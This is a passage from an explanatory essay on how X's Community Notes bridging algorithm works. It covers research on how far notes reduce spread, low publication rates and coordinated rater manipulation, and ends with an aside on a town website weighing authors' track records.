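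Suppose raters fall into two camps, with viewpoints of −1 and +1, and a typical rater gives a typical note 0.4. One camp gives the first note an average of 0.95 and the other gives it 0.15, while both give the second note 0.85. Nine-tenths of the raters belong to the camp that favors the first note, so it has the higher overall average, 0.87. But averaging the two camps with equal weight cancels the viewpoint term. The first note's helpfulness is then 0.55 − 0.4 = 0.15 and the second's is 0.85 − 0.4 = 0.45, so only the second appears.

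The software also discounts notes with few ratings, to guard against luck. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) describes the effect as equivalent to starting every note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. A note whose ratings would otherwise give it a helpfulness of 0.5 needs about 36 of them to reach 0.40. This is sensible for the same reason as hiding a new post's score for a while, and it has the same drawback.

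### What the notes achieve

Community notes seem to reduce a post's spread once they appear. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. About 17% of them got one. They compared each post that got a note with a blend of posts that had spread in the same way up to that moment but never got one. After the note appeared, reposts were 46% lower than they would otherwise have been, and likes were 44% lower.

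Over a post's whole life, however, the reductions were only 12% and 13%, which implies that about three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note arrived. Other estimates differ. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that one group of researchers first found that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 61% on average, and later found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

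Laprevotte reports that X publishes only 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post, and that Meta publishes 6%. In October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that 93.1% of the false claims it examined on X about the US midterm elections had no note (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026).

Some of these notes were missing because people disagreed about politics rather than about the evidence. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a rumour that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, law enforcement officials and the governor disputed it, and volunteers and AI systems wrote notes, but none of the notes won enough agreement to appear. Notes that do appear are usually good. In one study that Laprevotte cites, medical professionals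 judged 98% of the notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. Agreement between opposed raters is therefore decent evidence that a correction is right, but the absence of a note is almost no evidence about whether a post is true.

### Gaming agreement

Requiring agreement across opposing camps makes support harder to fake, since a thousand accounts from one camp are not enough, but faking it is still possible. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes at X's parent company, studied what would happen if a coordinated group of accounts pretended to hold opposing views. They estimate that fewer than ten ratings could have pushed up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. They tested only the core of the system, without X's other defences, and X has since added protection against this kind of manipulation.

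Raters need less pretence to block a note than to publish one, because they only have to prevent agreement. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested X's published software on simulated raters. A minority of 5–20% could suppress the helpful notes it targeted. Even when every rater was honest, the software failed to publish more than 40% of the helpful notes in every realistic condition tested. These figures depend on how the raters were simulated, and X's full system has further checks.

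This has probably also happened in practice. Indicator's *inside a pro conservative influence operation on community notes* describes five accounts that worked together during the 2024 British election to remove notes from 84 tweets by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservatives. They rated 97% of the corrective notes on those tweets as unhelpful and posted their own notes saying no correction was necessary. An unusually high share of the notes then disappeared. Indicator doesn't know who ran the accounts, and it acknowledges that their objections were sometimes right. Some of the notes might have disappeared anyway.

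X could publish more notes by asking for less evidence. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support is at least as strong, on eight counts, as that of several notes X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 past notes, this rule would have added 35,945, and raters judged them about as helpful as the notes that only X's system published. But for notes that both systems published, the rule was faster by a median of only 0.9 hours, a small saving when the average note takes more than a day. The replay also couldn't show how manipulators would adapt to it.

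The town site could check its interim signals against outcomes as they come in. In April the operators will know whether the bridge forecasts that residents trusted in January, or that both supporters and opponents of the council found helpful, were right more often than the others. They can't run that check on posts about why the river flooded. For those, the best they can do is show each author's record on questions the town has settled. A resident may reasonably give more weight to an explanation of the flood from someone who has been right about the river before.
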